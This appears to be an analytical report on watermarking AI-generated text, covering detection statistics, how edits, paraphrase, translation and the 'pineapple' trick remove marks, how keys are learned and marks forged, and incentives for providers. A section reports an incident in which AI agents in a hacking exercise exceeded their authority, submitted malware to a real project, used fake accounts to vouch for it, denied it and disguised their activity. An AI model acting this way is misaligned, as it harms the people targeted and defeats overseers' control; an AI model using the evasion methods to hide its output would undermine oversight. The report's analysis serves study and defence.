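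Light proofreading would therefore seldom lead to a flag. Suppose that Claude changes 20 tokens in a 400-token essay and that each change is a choice between two equally likely words. Under Aaronson's scoring, this would add about 10 to the total, while chance typically moves the score of a text that long by about 20. Heavier rewriting adds more. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could leave an AI signature in them. That seems unlikely for formatting and minor corrections, but the warning is justified for translation.

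Because a translator has to choose every word in the new language, a translation by Claude can carry as strong a watermark as an essay Claude wrote from scratch, even if all the facts and arguments came from a person. Anthropic describes its watermark as applying to content "generated and processed" by Claude. A flag on such a translation is a correct detection, but it doesn't prove that Claude wrote the original essay. Nemecek and colleagues write that OpenAI gave a related reason for holding back its watermark in 2024, when it worried that detection would burden non-native speakers most, since they rely more on AI for help with their writing.

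The score also does not measure how much of a text the model wrote. The 200-token passage with a choice at every fifth token had an average score of 220. A passage in which a person wrote 160 tokens and the model wrote 40, with an even choice at each of the 40, would have the same average. Li Xiang, first author of OpenAI's technical report on textGrain, told a Chinese newspaper in an interview that a positive result is a lead to follow up and cannot establish what share of a text came from a model (Fan Xiaoli, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, 2026).

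Google's released detector partly allows for the difficulty by returning one of three answers: watermarked, unwatermarked or uncertain. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for mixed text, and no provider has reported how often its detector flags human writing that its model has edited. This may be the most important missing figure for teachers and editors, because many people now use AI to edit their writing.

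### Comparison with post-hoc detectors

Post-hoc detectors, which classify a text by its style, had a poor reputation for several years. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023 because of low accuracy, and researchers found that others were much more likely to flag an essay if English was not its writer's first language. That finding does not directly apply to watermark detectors, because they check for a key, not for simple vocabulary.

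The current products are much better. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* criticises them but still calls them "extremely successful in many domains". *A flag is not a verdict*, an online article about both kinds of detector, describes a comparison in which three of four post-hoc tools produced no false positives and the earlier unfairness did not reappear. However, finding no false positives means little unless the sample is large. A tool that wrongly flags 1 per cent of human texts would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none in a sample of 300.

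In the same comparison, the tools missed a lot of AI text that someone had "humanised", or reworded to sound less like a machine. One tool's detection rate fell to 22.5 per cent and another's to 2.5 per cent. Rewording also weakens a watermark, so neither kind of detector is reliable against people trying to avoid it.

Post-hoc detectors have the same calibration problem as Google's trained detector. Their makers measure false positives on a sample of human writing, and the rate can be higher on text unlike that sample. Dao and colleagues cite the companies' own reports from 2026 that version 4 of Pangram flags as AI-generated some peer reviews that people wrote and then polished with AI, and that GPTZero's false positive rate is highest on short documents.

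A watermark's main advantage is that its pattern is unrelated to ordinary style. The blogger Sean Goedecke observes that a person is much more likely to accidentally write like Claude than to accidentally reproduce Claude's watermark. He rejects replacing watermarks with a check of whether Claude would have predicted each word of a suspicious text, because too much human writing would pass and running every Anthropic model on every text would be very expensive. A watermark would also remain detectable if models learned to write in a less recognisable style, whereas a post-hoc detector would need retraining.

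For a watermark with a known formula, the company can calculate the threshold that makes false positives as rare as it likes, provided the text is long enough. A post-hoc detector offers no comparable guarantee, but it can examine text from any model without the developer's help. A watermark detector cannot identify text from models that use another key or no watermark.

The two kinds of detector are therefore most useful together. If each wrongly flags 1 per cent of human essays and their errors are unrelated, both will flag only about one in 10,000. The errors should be largely unrelated, because the watermark key has nothing to do with style. But a university that required both flags would miss every AI-written essay that either detector missed. Requiring both would also do little to protect a student who wrote an essay in Polish and asked Claude to translate it, since the English text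 could have Claude's style and its watermark.

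## How the mark is lost or forged, and which models never carry it

A detector can find a watermark only while enough of the model's tokens remain in their original order. Anyone who rewrites AI text, honestly or otherwise, removes some of that evidence. People can also forge a company's watermark or use a model that leaves none.

### Why editing weakens the score

A replacement word is chosen without the key, so on average it adds no more to the score than a word in unmarked text. It also spoils the evidence from the next few words. textGrain and SynthID-Text use the four preceding tokens, so one changed token gives the detector the wrong numbers for the following four. The numbers are right again after that, so a change at the start of an essay doesn't affect the end.

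A token therefore still counts as evidence of the watermark only if it and the four tokens before it are all unchanged. If an editor changes a tenth of the tokens at random, about 59 per cent (0.9^5) still count. If the editor changes a quarter, about 24 per cent (0.75^5) do.

The detection rate can fall faster still, because the score has to stay above a threshold. Under Aaronson's scoring, 200-token passages with an even choice between two words at every token averaged 300, above the threshold of about 234. If the method used four preceding tokens and an editor changed a quarter of each passage, the average would fall to about 224, and the detector would find only about one passage in four. It would still find about nine in ten 1,000-token passages with the same share of changes.

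A method that uses only one preceding token survives editing much better. After the same editing, 56 per cent of the tokens still carry evidence of the mark, and the detector would find more than nine in ten passages even when they are only 200 tokens long. However, this method produces more of the bad keys that Dao and colleagues found, and outsiders can learn its pattern more easily.

OpenAI's tests of textGrain show a similar decline. *How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026) cites press reports that replacing 10 per cent of the words with synonyms cut detection from about 92 to about 66 per cent. Rijo reports that after 25 per cent of the words were changed, the detector found only 17 per cent of passages. The target false positive rate was again 1 per cent. The starting rate of 92 per cent lies between OpenAI's results for psychology passages of 200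 and 400 tokens, which suggests that the edited passages were a few hundred tokens long.

The 17 per cent figure would be too pessimistic for a long essay and for many kinds of real editing. Someone who rewrites one paragraph in four has also changed about a quarter of the words, but nearly three quarters of the tokens still carry evidence of the watermark.

### From copying to translation

Copying an excerpt barely damages the watermark. The detector loses only the evidence from the excerpt's first four tokens, because the text before them is missing.

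Anthropic says Claude's watermark survives light editing but not a complete rewrite, and Nemecek and colleagues find this consistent with published tests of SynthID-Text. In short texts, the mark survives only very light editing, since OpenAI lost more than a quarter of its detections when one word in ten changed. Correcting the typing errors in a long report would damage the mark far less than adjusting every sentence of an email.

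Mixing AI text with human writing dilutes the marked tokens without changing them. Suppose someone puts 200 marked tokens, each chosen from two equally likely words, into a 2,000-token article. Those tokens add about 100 to the article's score, but the score of an article that long typically varies by about 45 by chance. At a 1 per cent false positive rate, the detector would flag the article a little less than half the time. It could score the article in sections, but each extra section would add another chance of a false positive.

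Paraphrasing is much more damaging, because it changes words in nearly every sentence. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) found that detection accuracy dropped sharply after even light paraphrasing or translation. Hamamoto also cites *Mark My Words*, a comparison of watermarks in which paraphrasing by a language model removed even the best one more than 60 per cent of the time. Translation replaces every token, so almost nothing of a pattern in the choice of English words survives in a French version.

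Nemecek and colleagues point out that Anthropic's watermark largely survives light edits but that a thorough paraphrase removes it. They therefore reject two complaints that critics made when it was announced, that it was too easy to remove to be useful and that nobody could escape it. Many people evidently wanted to remove it, because a program that promised to do so collected more than 10,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week. Nobody had published evidence that the program worked.

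The effect of paraphrasing also depends on who does it. If someone asks Gemini to reword an essay by Claude, most of Anthropic's watermark will disappear, but the new version will carry Google's. To get an unmarked essay, the user has to reword it by hand or find a model that doesn't mark its output. The more services apply a watermark, the harder it becomes to end up with unmarked text by accident or by using the most convenient chatbot.

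### Why no watermark can be permanent

A better watermark might survive more editing, but only up to a limit. *Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) defines a watermark as strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. The paper proves that, under two assumptions, no watermark is strong, even if the company keeps its key secret and the attacker does not know which method it uses.

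One assumption is that the attacker can tell whether a text answers the prompt as well as the original did. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can turn the original into almost any other good answer.

The proof relies on only a small share of the good answers to a prompt matching the key, since otherwise the detector would flag a lot of text that the model never wrote. The attacker begins with a marked answer and makes small changes one at a time, rejecting any that lower the quality. After enough steps, the text hardly depends on where it started, so it is no more likely to match the key than any other good answer.

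The final text does not have to mean the same thing as the original. A student who wants an essay on the causes of the First World War can accept any essay that would earn the same grade. This gives the attacker more freedom than ordinary paraphrasing, which sometimes fails to remove the mark because it leaves whole phrases intact.

Zhang and colleagues argue that both assumptions are realistic. A model that can write a good answer can usually recognise one, and a much weaker model can propose the small changes. The assumption that an attacker can move between good answers is hard to avoid, because watermarking also depends on the model having many good answers to choose from. If a prompt has only one correct answer, the attacker cannot move to another, but the company cannot mark that answer either.

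The researchers tested the attack on three watermarks in text from Llama 2, a small open-weight model. Before the attack, average detection scores were 3.5 to 8.2 standard deviations above those of unmarked text. Afterwards they were 0.7 to 1.6 above, too low for a detector with a 5 per cent false positive rate to flag. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated the attacked texts slightly worse than the originals, with average scores between −0.07 and −0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. These comparisons covered only texts from which the attack had removed the mark.

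The theorem's conclusion is about determined attackers, and for them it is hard to dispute. Zhang and colleagues expect its assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve. But the theorem does not show that removal is quick or cheap, or that most people will attempt it. Someone who pastes a chatbot's answer into an email unchanged leaves the watermark in place. Zhang and colleagues also expect weaker watermarks to remain useful for keeping AI text out of training data and for making cheating less convenient.

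### Watermarks in the meaning of a sentence

Semantic watermarks are designed to survive rewording by marking a sentence's meaning rather than its tokens. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (Phan, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes several that work one sentence at a time. A separate program converts each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. SemStamp divides the space of possible embeddings into regions and uses the key to select which are acceptable. If the model drafts a sentence whose embedding falls in an unacceptable region, it drafts another.

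Suppose half of the regions are acceptable. An unmarked text of 20 sentences would have about ten in acceptable regions, and would reach 16 by chance about 0.6 per cent of the time. A marked text would have all 20. If a paraphrase gave each sentence a one-in-five chance of moving to a random region, 18 would still be acceptable on average, and a detector with a threshold of 16 would find the mark about 96 per cent of the time. A paraphrase that thorough could destroy nearly all the evidence in a token watermark.

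The model in this example has to write every sentence twice on average, which would be expensive for a company that serves millions of people. Short texts also provide little evidence, since a 200-token passage may contain only ten sentences. Phan and colleagues note that the detector depends on the particular program that computes the embeddings, so a company would have to keep old versions to check old texts. Quality may also suffer, because choosing between sentences with different meanings affects what the model tells the user. Gruber's objection to interference would therefore have more force here than against a choice between "grey" and "overcast".

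By 2026 research on semantic watermarks had made real progress. Aaronson wrote that the approach "actually seems to work", although it has no theoretical guarantees. The 2025 study of SynthID-Text proposed a hybrid called SynGuard, which adds a semantic signal to Google's token watermark to help it survive synonym substitution and paraphrasing. The watermarks that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral have described all still work on tokens. A semantic watermark would make ordinary paraphrasing much less effective, but the impossibility theorem applies to it too, because an attacker can change the meaning.

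### Forged marks

Spoofing means producing text that carries a provider's watermark but was not written by that provider's model. Making a watermark harder to remove can make spoofing easier. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study for the European Commission, explains that if a watermark survives editing, somebody can add harmful content to a marked text and the detector will still attribute the result to the provider. Changing only a few words may be enough to reverse an article's main claim, and this would leave nearly all of the watermark evidence in place.

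An outsider can also try to learn the pattern from many marked responses and then write new text that matches it. Hamamoto cites work by Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, who in 2024 approximated a watermark's secret rule for less than $50. This knowledge also helped them remove the mark, with a success rate above 80 per cent. One version of the red-green method keeps the same green list throughout, which makes the mark robust to editing but, as Nemecek and colleagues note, easier to reverse-engineer.

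A forged mark may do more harm than a missing one, because it gives the reader false evidence about where the text came from. A missing mark leaves the reader with no evidence, as with any text from an unmarked model. A forgery could make a company appear responsible for hate speech, or a journalist appear to have used a chatbot to write an article. A very low false positive rate would make the accusation more convincing, even though that rate covers only chance matches, not forgeries. If forgeries became common, people who had used a model could also claim that somebody had forged the mark.

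Digitally signed metadata is much harder to forge. Puccetti recommends combining it with a watermark for general-purpose chatbots, but the study warns that the combination does not prevent spoofing. A forger can delete the signed metadata, edit the text and leave the watermark, which still points to the company. A company that keeps logs could check whether its model had produced the disputed words. It could also change its key regularly to limit what an outsider can learn, but its detector would then have to try every old key on an old text, and each attempt could produce a false positive.

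### Models outside any scheme

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that the network learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Like someone who had stolen a model, these users control the software that draws the tokens and can leave the watermark out. The developer could distribute watermarking software with the model, but users would not have to use it, and if the software came with the key, anyone could forge the mark. Mistral, which publishes the weights of some of its models, can apply its watermark to text it generates on its own servers, but not to text from a copy that somebody runs elsewhere.

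Puccetti suggests structural marking for open-weight models, meaning that the mark is built into the model itself. In GaussMark, an example described by Dao and colleagues, the developer adds a small amount of random noise to one block of the weights and uses that noise as the key. The noise slightly changes how likely the model is to write a given text. To check a text, the detector uses the original model to calculate how the weights in that block would have to change to make the text more probable. If those changes line up with the noise much better than they would by chance, the altered model probably wrote the text.

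Replacing the sampling software does not remove GaussMark's watermark, because the altered weights affect every next-token distribution. The scores of unmarked text also follow a known formula, as they do in Aaronson's method. But changing the weights gives up the guarantee of a distortion-free watermark. The developer also has to keep the original model private, because anyone with both versions could subtract one set of weights from the other and obtain the noise. GaussMark therefore comes too late for models whose original weights are already public.

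Anyone who downloads a marked model can change it. Phan and colleagues say that fine-tuning a model (training it further on new data) or merging it with another can weaken marks of this kind. Many users do both for reasons unrelated to watermarking, so a mark could fade without anybody trying to remove it. Detection may also require many outputs, which is more practical for a developer who suspects a rival of copying its model than for a teacher with one essay. Some marks in the weights are meant to identify the model rather than its text. EmMark, for example, puts a signature in selected weights so that a developer can recognise a copy of its model.

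### How much the gap matters

Open-weight models matter more because some of them write well, and Puccetti calls several comparable with closed models. By December 2026 the best open-weight models, which come from Chinese developers, were some months behind the leading closed ones. That gap may be a serious disadvantage in scientific research or difficult programming, but it is unlikely to matter for a school essay, a fake product review or a political comment, which the leading models could already write convincingly years ago. Rewording a marked text requires even less ability.

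This arguably defeats the purpose of watermarking, because the people with most reason to hide their use of AI can choose an unmarked model. A commenter on Aaronson's blog argued that watermarks "don't stop any real criminals" because they are so easy to remove, and anyone using an unmarked open-weight model has no watermark to remove. A common scheme among the large providers would not prevent people from using such models.

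The other reading is that most people use whichever chatbot is familiar and convenient, so marking the largest services would still cover most AI text. Puccetti's list of widely used chat tools from October 2025 partly supports both readings. Six of the nine had open weights, but ChatGPT, which did not, was the most widely used. The study gives no usage shares, and even accurate shares of users would not settle the question, because one automated account can write more text than thousands of ordinary users. OpenAI also marks its text by default only in the European Union, so current coverage is lower than ChatGPT's popularity suggests.

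Suppose that watermarked services produced 90 per cent of all AI text. A teacher whose students used the usual chatbots and made few changes to the output could expect most of their AI-written essays to carry a mark. A social network looking for an organised propaganda campaign could expect a much smaller share of the posts to carry one, because the organisers could use an unwatermarked model for everything they posted.

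## Which harms a text watermark can reduce

Aaronson told Filan that researchers make progress only when experiments or a clear mathematical theory can show them they are wrong. His case for counting watermarking as AI safety work starts from this view. For years he avoided research on controlling superhuman AI because he thought it had neither, although he accepted that the danger might be real. Models like GPT-3 changed his mind because researchers could now test which safety measures worked on real systems.

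Aaronson (2023) calls his position "reform AI alignment", in contrast to an "orthodox" kind that concentrates on the risk of AI killing everyone. In his slides, *Reform AI Alignment*, he advises, "Whatever the worry, start where you can make progress!" The slides list watermarking alongside six other topics, including how to interpret neural networks and how to test models for dangerous abilities.

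The amount of text a watermark detector needs provably grows with the inverse square of the average entropy per token and with the logarithm of the confidence required. Halving the entropy quadruples the text needed, while reducing the permitted error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 only doubles it.

It is less clear that this progress will help make superhuman AI safer. Aaronson thinks it will, provided that dangerous abilities develop gradually. He expects AI systems to deceive people badly before they learn to do it well, which would give researchers time to learn from the failures. He concedes that the problem would look impossible if AI went straight from harmless to secretly plotting. But even if these abilities develop gradually, progress on a measurable problem may not help with the larger one. A watermark detector shows whose software generated a text, but finding out whether a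 model is deceiving its developer requires quite different evidence.

In early 2025, the writer Erik Hoel argued in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, that the US government should require robust watermarks. His reasons were partly cheating, bots and election interference, and partly AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves over many steps. If an agent got loose on the internet, he argued, "it would leave a statistical trace in its wake".

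In his slides, Aaronson claims only that watermarking addresses "most (?)" near-term misuses. The question mark is justified, because how much a watermark helps depends on the length of the text, whether anyone has a reason to check it, and how hard the writer tries to avoid detection.

### Student cheating

Watermarks suit coursework because essays are often long enough to test, teachers have a reason to test them, and many students will hand in a chatbot's answer with few changes. Without tools, AI-written answers can be very hard to detect. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted answers written entirely by AI to real exams, and 94 per cent went undetected, according to an article by Anda Bologa for the think tank CEPA. A watermark that exposed even half of such answers would be a large improvement.

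A student may paste only a few AI-generated paragraphs into an essay. Sander and colleagues designed TextSeal's detector to search for marked segments within a document, and its detection confidence stayed high when only a tenth of the text was marked.

Bologa objects that a watermark cannot show who did the thinking. She describes an analyst who spends a week on research and then asks a model to make the English sound natural, so the model may choose every word of the final version. She also cites a Carnegie Mellon study in which AI cut graduate students' average writing time by 65 per cent and improved their writing, with larger gains for those who used English as a second language.

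How much this matters depends on the rules of the course. If students must choose their own words, a watermark is direct evidence about whether they did. If they may use AI to improve their English, a teacher would need other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation about the argument.

### Fake reviews, spam and propaganda

A single fake review is usually too short to test reliably for a watermark. For example, suppose a review has 65 tokens, or about 50 words, and that two words are equally likely at one token in five, while only one word is possible at each of the others. Under Aaronson's scoring, with a false positive rate of 1 per cent, a detector would find the watermark in only about one such review in twenty.

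A shopping website can do much better, because it can combine all the reviews from one account, or from a group of accounts opened on the same day. Spam is harmful because of its volume, which also gives the detector more text to score. If the website scored 20 of these reviews together, the detector would find more than 80% of marked batches. A batch of 100 would score about eight standard deviations above unmarked text, enough to pass even a threshold that allows one false positive in 40,000.

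The website would still have to choose the right accounts to combine. It would also need other evidence that the reviews were fake, since a real customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up a real complaint.

A platform could combine political comments in the same way, but the people behind an organised campaign are more likely to avoid the watermark. Hoel accepts that they could reword each message with an unmarked model, and replies that this would double the computing they need. But that computing costs very little. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, a campaign would pay 65 cents to generate 10,000 comments of 65 tokens, and roughly as much again to reword them. If it used an unmarked open-weight model from the start, it would not need to reword anything.

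Some campaigns will still use an ordinary chatbot, through carelessness or because it writes better. The company that runs the chatbot doesn't need a watermark to investigate those accounts, because it can see what they asked for. A watermark is more useful when somebody else finds the comments first. The platform where they were posted could then tell which company's model had probably written them and ask that company to search its records for the accounts.

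### Fraud and impersonation

Text watermarks are poorly suited to reducing fraud. The victim often reads a few short messages in private and has no reason to put them through a detector. An email service could check incoming messages automatically, but banks and shops also use chatbots to write to customers, so a watermark would not distinguish a fraudulent message from a genuine one.

Impersonation was one of Aaronson's original worries. Suppose someone publishes an offensive email in a politician's style, and a detector finds Google's watermark in it. The result suggests that Gemini wrote or edited the email, which makes a denial somewhat more believable. It doesn't prove the denial is true, because the politician could have used Gemini.

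Conversely, people can invent an outrageous answer and attribute it to a chatbot. Aaronson suggested a simpler remedy than watermarking, which is for the company to let users link to an authorised copy of a conversation. A watermark would then add little, since anyone who wanted to prove that the chatbot gave the answer could supply the link.

### Keeping AI text out of training data

Developers train new models on text from the internet, which contains a growing amount of AI writing. A model trained on too much output from earlier models may pick up their mistakes and habits. Sander and colleagues list preventing this as one use of a watermark.

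Here the developer holds the key, runs the detector on its own computers, and usually has whole web pages to test. Most of the people who put the text online had no reason to remove the watermark. A false positive also does less harm than it does in a university, because the developer loses one usable document and nobody is accused.

The developer would still need a detector that works equally well on different kinds of writing. Filtering with the trained SynthID-Text detector that Dao and colleagues tested would discard far too much human-written code and too many court opinions. Google could also filter out Gemini's text this way, but not Claude's. This use mainly protects the quality of future models and is only indirectly related to safety.

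### Detecting copied models

A company can train its own model (the student) on the answers of a rival's model (the teacher), which is called distillation. The teacher's owner has a commercial reason to object, but distillation is also a safety concern because the student may acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) cites reports by Anthropic and Google's threat intelligence group that rivals were harvesting models' answers for this purpose.

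A watermark can survive distillation. If the teacher's key favours "overcast" after certain words, "overcast" appears there more often in the student's training data, and the student becomes slightly more likely to write it. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive. An earlier detector looked for these preferences in the student's own writing, but the student can learn them only where the same preceding tokens recur, so the method works badly when the preferences depend on several preceding tokens.

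Chang and colleagues, who work at Meta, developed a more sensitive test. They take a small reference model and calculate how its parameters would have to change to make the suspect's text more probable. They do the same for text that the teacher produced with its real key and with each of 999 decoy keys. After removing the changes that unrelated models have in common, they check which key's changes are most like the suspect's. If the suspect has no connection with the real key, that key has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the closest match.

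The researchers trained 1,200 student models for each of three versions of the watermark, using a watermarked teacher model's solutions to mathematical problems. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the new test detected 79 per cent of students when the watermark used one preceding token and 45 per cent when it used three. The earlier detector found 29 per cent and 1.3 per cent respectively. SynthID-Text and textGrain use four preceding tokens. The experiment did not test four, which would probably make detection harder still.

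The owner of the teacher model can query the suspect model as often as access allows, so it does not have to rely on one short text. The test used about a million tokens from each student. The owner also has to query the model on the right subject, because the test worked well on problems like those in the training data but was close to chance on computer code and ordinary conversation. It was also no better than chance when only a tenth of the training answers carried the watermark.

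A copier can defeat the test with ordinary further training. Chang and colleagues continued to train some of the students on unmarked reasoning examples. The test then detected only 3 per cent of them at a 5 per cent false positive rate, even with the most detectable version of the watermark. The extra training also raised the students' average score on a mathematics test by about five points, so a copier might well do it without intending to remove the watermark. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, did not defeat the test.

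A copier who knows about the watermark can also remove it by rewording the harvested answers before training. Mehrabi and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Asking Back*, cite research in which this removed the watermark and kept the knowledge. They propose marking the way a model interacts with its users instead of the tokens it chooses. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) addresses copying in which the student model learns only from the scores the teacher model gives the student's answers, not from the teacher's text. Small adjustments to those scores can also leave a detectable mark in the student.

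These methods could provide evidence against a careless copier, but they do not prevent copying. By the time a company finds its watermark in a rival's model, the rival has already copied what the company wanted to protect.

### Agents acting on their own

Hoel's claim about agents is the one most closely connected with losing control of AI, and it can be tested against an incident in July 2026. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking exercise that the institute gave several models on a simulated network. AISI had given the agents access to the real internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In 10 of 122 attempts, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

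In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub and used fake identities to persuade its maintainer to accept it. When another user warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it and posted support from a second account. According to the news site The Record, the agent timed the endorsements to look independent. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

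The agent's text almost certainly carried no watermark. Anthropic promised to mark output from launch only for models launched in the EU on or after 2 August 2026, and the incident ended on 28 July.

A watermark in Mythos 5's text would have been hard to detect in the comments that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, which are only a sentence or two long. In one, the second account claims "I reviewed the code myself" and reports finding no malware. That comment has about 20 tokens, and a detector that needs the four preceding tokens to score each one could score only about 16. Even if the model had had two equally likely words to choose from at every token, the detector would have found the watermark only about a quarter of the time.

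GitHub could have tested the comments together with the agent's other messages, since the activity went on for more than a day. A positive result would have cast some doubt on the second account's claim to be an independent reviewer. But many honest programmers use Claude to write code and comments, so the watermark would have been much weaker evidence than the malware.

AISI discovered the incident when its security team received an alert that data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then read the records of the agent's actions, and within an hour they had stopped every test run.

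Anthropic also used records to look for more incidents like the four already found in its own models' hacking tests. It searched transcripts for signs of internet access, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as serious. When an agent runs on a company's servers, these records include commands and private reasoning that the agent never publishes, so they hold far more information than a watermark.

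The maintainer had no such records. With a watermark, the project could have identified which company to contact, and that company could have searched its transcripts for the agent. But this requires a detector that outsiders can use. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, noted in November that most people still could not test for Claude's watermark.

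A capable agent could also easily avoid Hoel's trace. The agent in July edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. An agent willing to do that could reword its messages with an open-weight model. If it had copied its parameters to another computer, it could leave out the watermark. A watermark is therefore most likely to expose agents that are not trying to hide or do not know about the watermark.

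The incident does support Aaronson's prediction that clumsy deception would come before skilled deception. People had a chance to learn from it, but that was thanks to network monitoring and a careful maintainer.

### Harms that leave no text to check

A watermark does not stop someone from privately following a model's instructions for making a weapon or breaking into a network. Safeguards against such misuse have to work during the model's training or while it is answering.

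A watermark also does not show what a model is trying to do. A model's lies and honest answers carry the same kind of mark, so the detector cannot help a developer who suspects that the model is hiding its abilities or pursuing its own goal.

### Whether a small obstacle deters people

Critics have dismissed watermarking as a way to catch lazy students, unrelated to real AI safety. Some ways to evade a watermark take almost no skill. Aaronson's slides describe asking for an essay with the word "pineapple" between every two words, then deleting the pineapples. The model chose each word with "pineapple" among the preceding tokens, so after the deletion the detector recomputes the wrong numbers. A company could refuse such requests, but a student could instead ask for the essay in Spanish and translate it.

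The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in August 2026 that a little extra effort deters most people. Anyone can already run an AI-written essay through Pangram and keep changing it until it passes, but in his experience hardly anyone does, and people get caught. He adds that a student who removes a watermark can no longer claim to have misunderstood the rules. A student who removes it by rewriting the whole essay in their own words has done what the teacher wanted.

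His evidence misses the people who successfully used Pangram to disguise their work, because nobody notices them. Disguising text could also become easier. If a free program reliably removed watermarks with one click, watermarking would deter few of the people who now find rewording tedious. Still, his general point is plausible. Many students cheat because it is easy, and some will stop if it becomes riskier or more trouble.

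Deterring most people is valuable when many people each do a little harm, as with cheating or casual spam. If half of the students who would have submitted AI essays write their own, roughly half of the problem is gone. Deterring half of terrorists or rogue agents would offer much less protection, because a single one that avoids the watermark can do the damage. The critics are therefore right about the most dangerous harms, but too quick to dismiss the value of a watermark against more common ones.

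### When a missing mark reassures people wrongly

Mowshowitz worries most that cheats will remove the watermark and then offer the negative result as proof of innocence. Anthropic warns that its detector cannot confirm that a person wrote a text. People may ignore the warning, especially if they already trust the detector's positive results.

A negative result is stronger evidence that a person wrote a text when the detector finds a larger share of AI texts. If AI wrote 200 of 1,000 essays, and the detector finds 140 of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 800, then AI wrote 60 of the 852 essays without a flag. A negative result therefore reduces the chance that AI wrote an essay from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent, which is useful but far from proof that a person wrote it.

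Suppose a campaign uses AI to write 200 of 1,000 political comments, and avoids the watermark so well that the detector flags only ten. About 19 per cent of the unflagged comments are still by AI, compared with 20 per cent of all comments before the test. A platform that labelled the unflagged comments "human" would be helping the campaign. It would be safer to report only that the detector did not find a particular company's watermark.

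### Whether watermarking distracts from harder problems

Watermarking could also let governments and companies appear to have dealt with AI safety when they have not. Hoel recommended it partly because it was politically easy. California's governor had recently vetoed SB 1047, a more ambitious AI safety bill, and Hoel argued that a watermarking order would be "a massive win for AI safety" without explicitly being about safety. A government could issue such an order and feel less pressure to require anything harder, such as tests for dangerous abilities.

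The risk seems smaller in research. Aaronson came to AI safety from quantum computing at OpenAI's invitation, and only then looked for a problem that his field could help with. He probably would not have spent his year there on research into deceptive models otherwise.

A dispute over watermarking can divert public attention from other issues. When Anthropic announced its watermark, many people reacted angrily. Mowshowitz thought their anger was far out of proportion to a change with almost no downsides. He quotes one commentator who complained that the outcry was drowning out criticism of other things Anthropic had done that deserved it more.

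## Why providers held back on their own

A watermark in AI-written text helps the teacher who receives an essay, the shopper who reads a review or the website that is looking for fake accounts, but seldom the customer who pays for the text. Phan and colleagues observe that the organisation that pays for a watermark may not be the one that uses it to check a text. If only one provider watermarks its text, it therefore gives some customers a reason to leave and gets little in return.

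*Watermarking is a No-Go*, a letter in the AI newsletter The Batch, gives the example of marketers who want their web pages to rank highly in search results. If search engines ranked AI text lower, these marketers would choose a model whose output nobody could identify. A monopoly could watermark its text without losing customers, because they would have nowhere else to go, but the letter says a monopoly would be much worse than having no watermarks.

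### A two-provider example

In April 2023, OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users about watermarking, and nearly 30 per cent said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text and a rival did not. We can combine this figure with a few invented numbers to build a simple model of the choice that providers faced.

Suppose A and B are the only two providers and each has business worth 100. If only one marks its text, 30 per cent of its users move a third of their use to the other, so it loses business worth 10 to its rival. Running the watermark costs 1. Teachers, readers and platforms gain 20 if both providers mark their text but only 5 if one does, because the people who most want to hide their use of a model switch to the provider that doesn't.

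| | A's business | B's business | Benefit to everyone else |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither marks | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Only A marks | 89 | 110 | 5 |
| Only B marks | 110 | 89 | 5 |
| Both mark | 99 | 99 | 20 |

Whatever provider B does, provider A earns 11 more by not marking its text. If B doesn't mark, A earns 100 instead of 89, and if B does, A earns 110 instead of 99. B faces the same choice, so neither marks, even though if both did, they would lose only 2 in total and everyone else would gain 20. Promising each other to mark would not help much, since either could earn 11 more by breaking the promise.

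Now suppose a law fines any provider 15 for not marking. A then does better by marking whatever B does, getting 99 instead of 95 if B marks and 89 instead of 85 if B refuses. Once both comply, their customers have no unmarked rival to move to, so the law costs each provider only 1.

A third provider, C, can undo this if the law does not apply to it. Suppose C also has business worth 100 and never marks its text. Suppose too that customers who leave a marked provider divide equally among the unmarked ones. If A and B both obey the law, they get 89 each and C gets 120. If A disobeys while B obeys, A keeps its own customers, gains 5 from B and pays the fine, which leaves it with 90. A now does slightly better by breaking the law, and so would B in A's position.

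A fine above 16 would make both comply again. But each would be 11 worse off than with no law, so they would have good reason to lobby against it or stop selling in countries that enforce it. The Batch similarly argued that national rules give providers abroad an incentive to ignore them.

The weakest assumption is that business worth 10 would move. People often say they will stop using a product and then keep using it. If business worth only 1 moved, the gain from not marking would fall from 11 to 2. A provider that valued the watermark at 3 for its own purposes, such as keeping its models' output out of its training data, would then mark its text even without a law. How much the providers needed a law therefore depends on how many customers would have left.

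### OpenAI's decision

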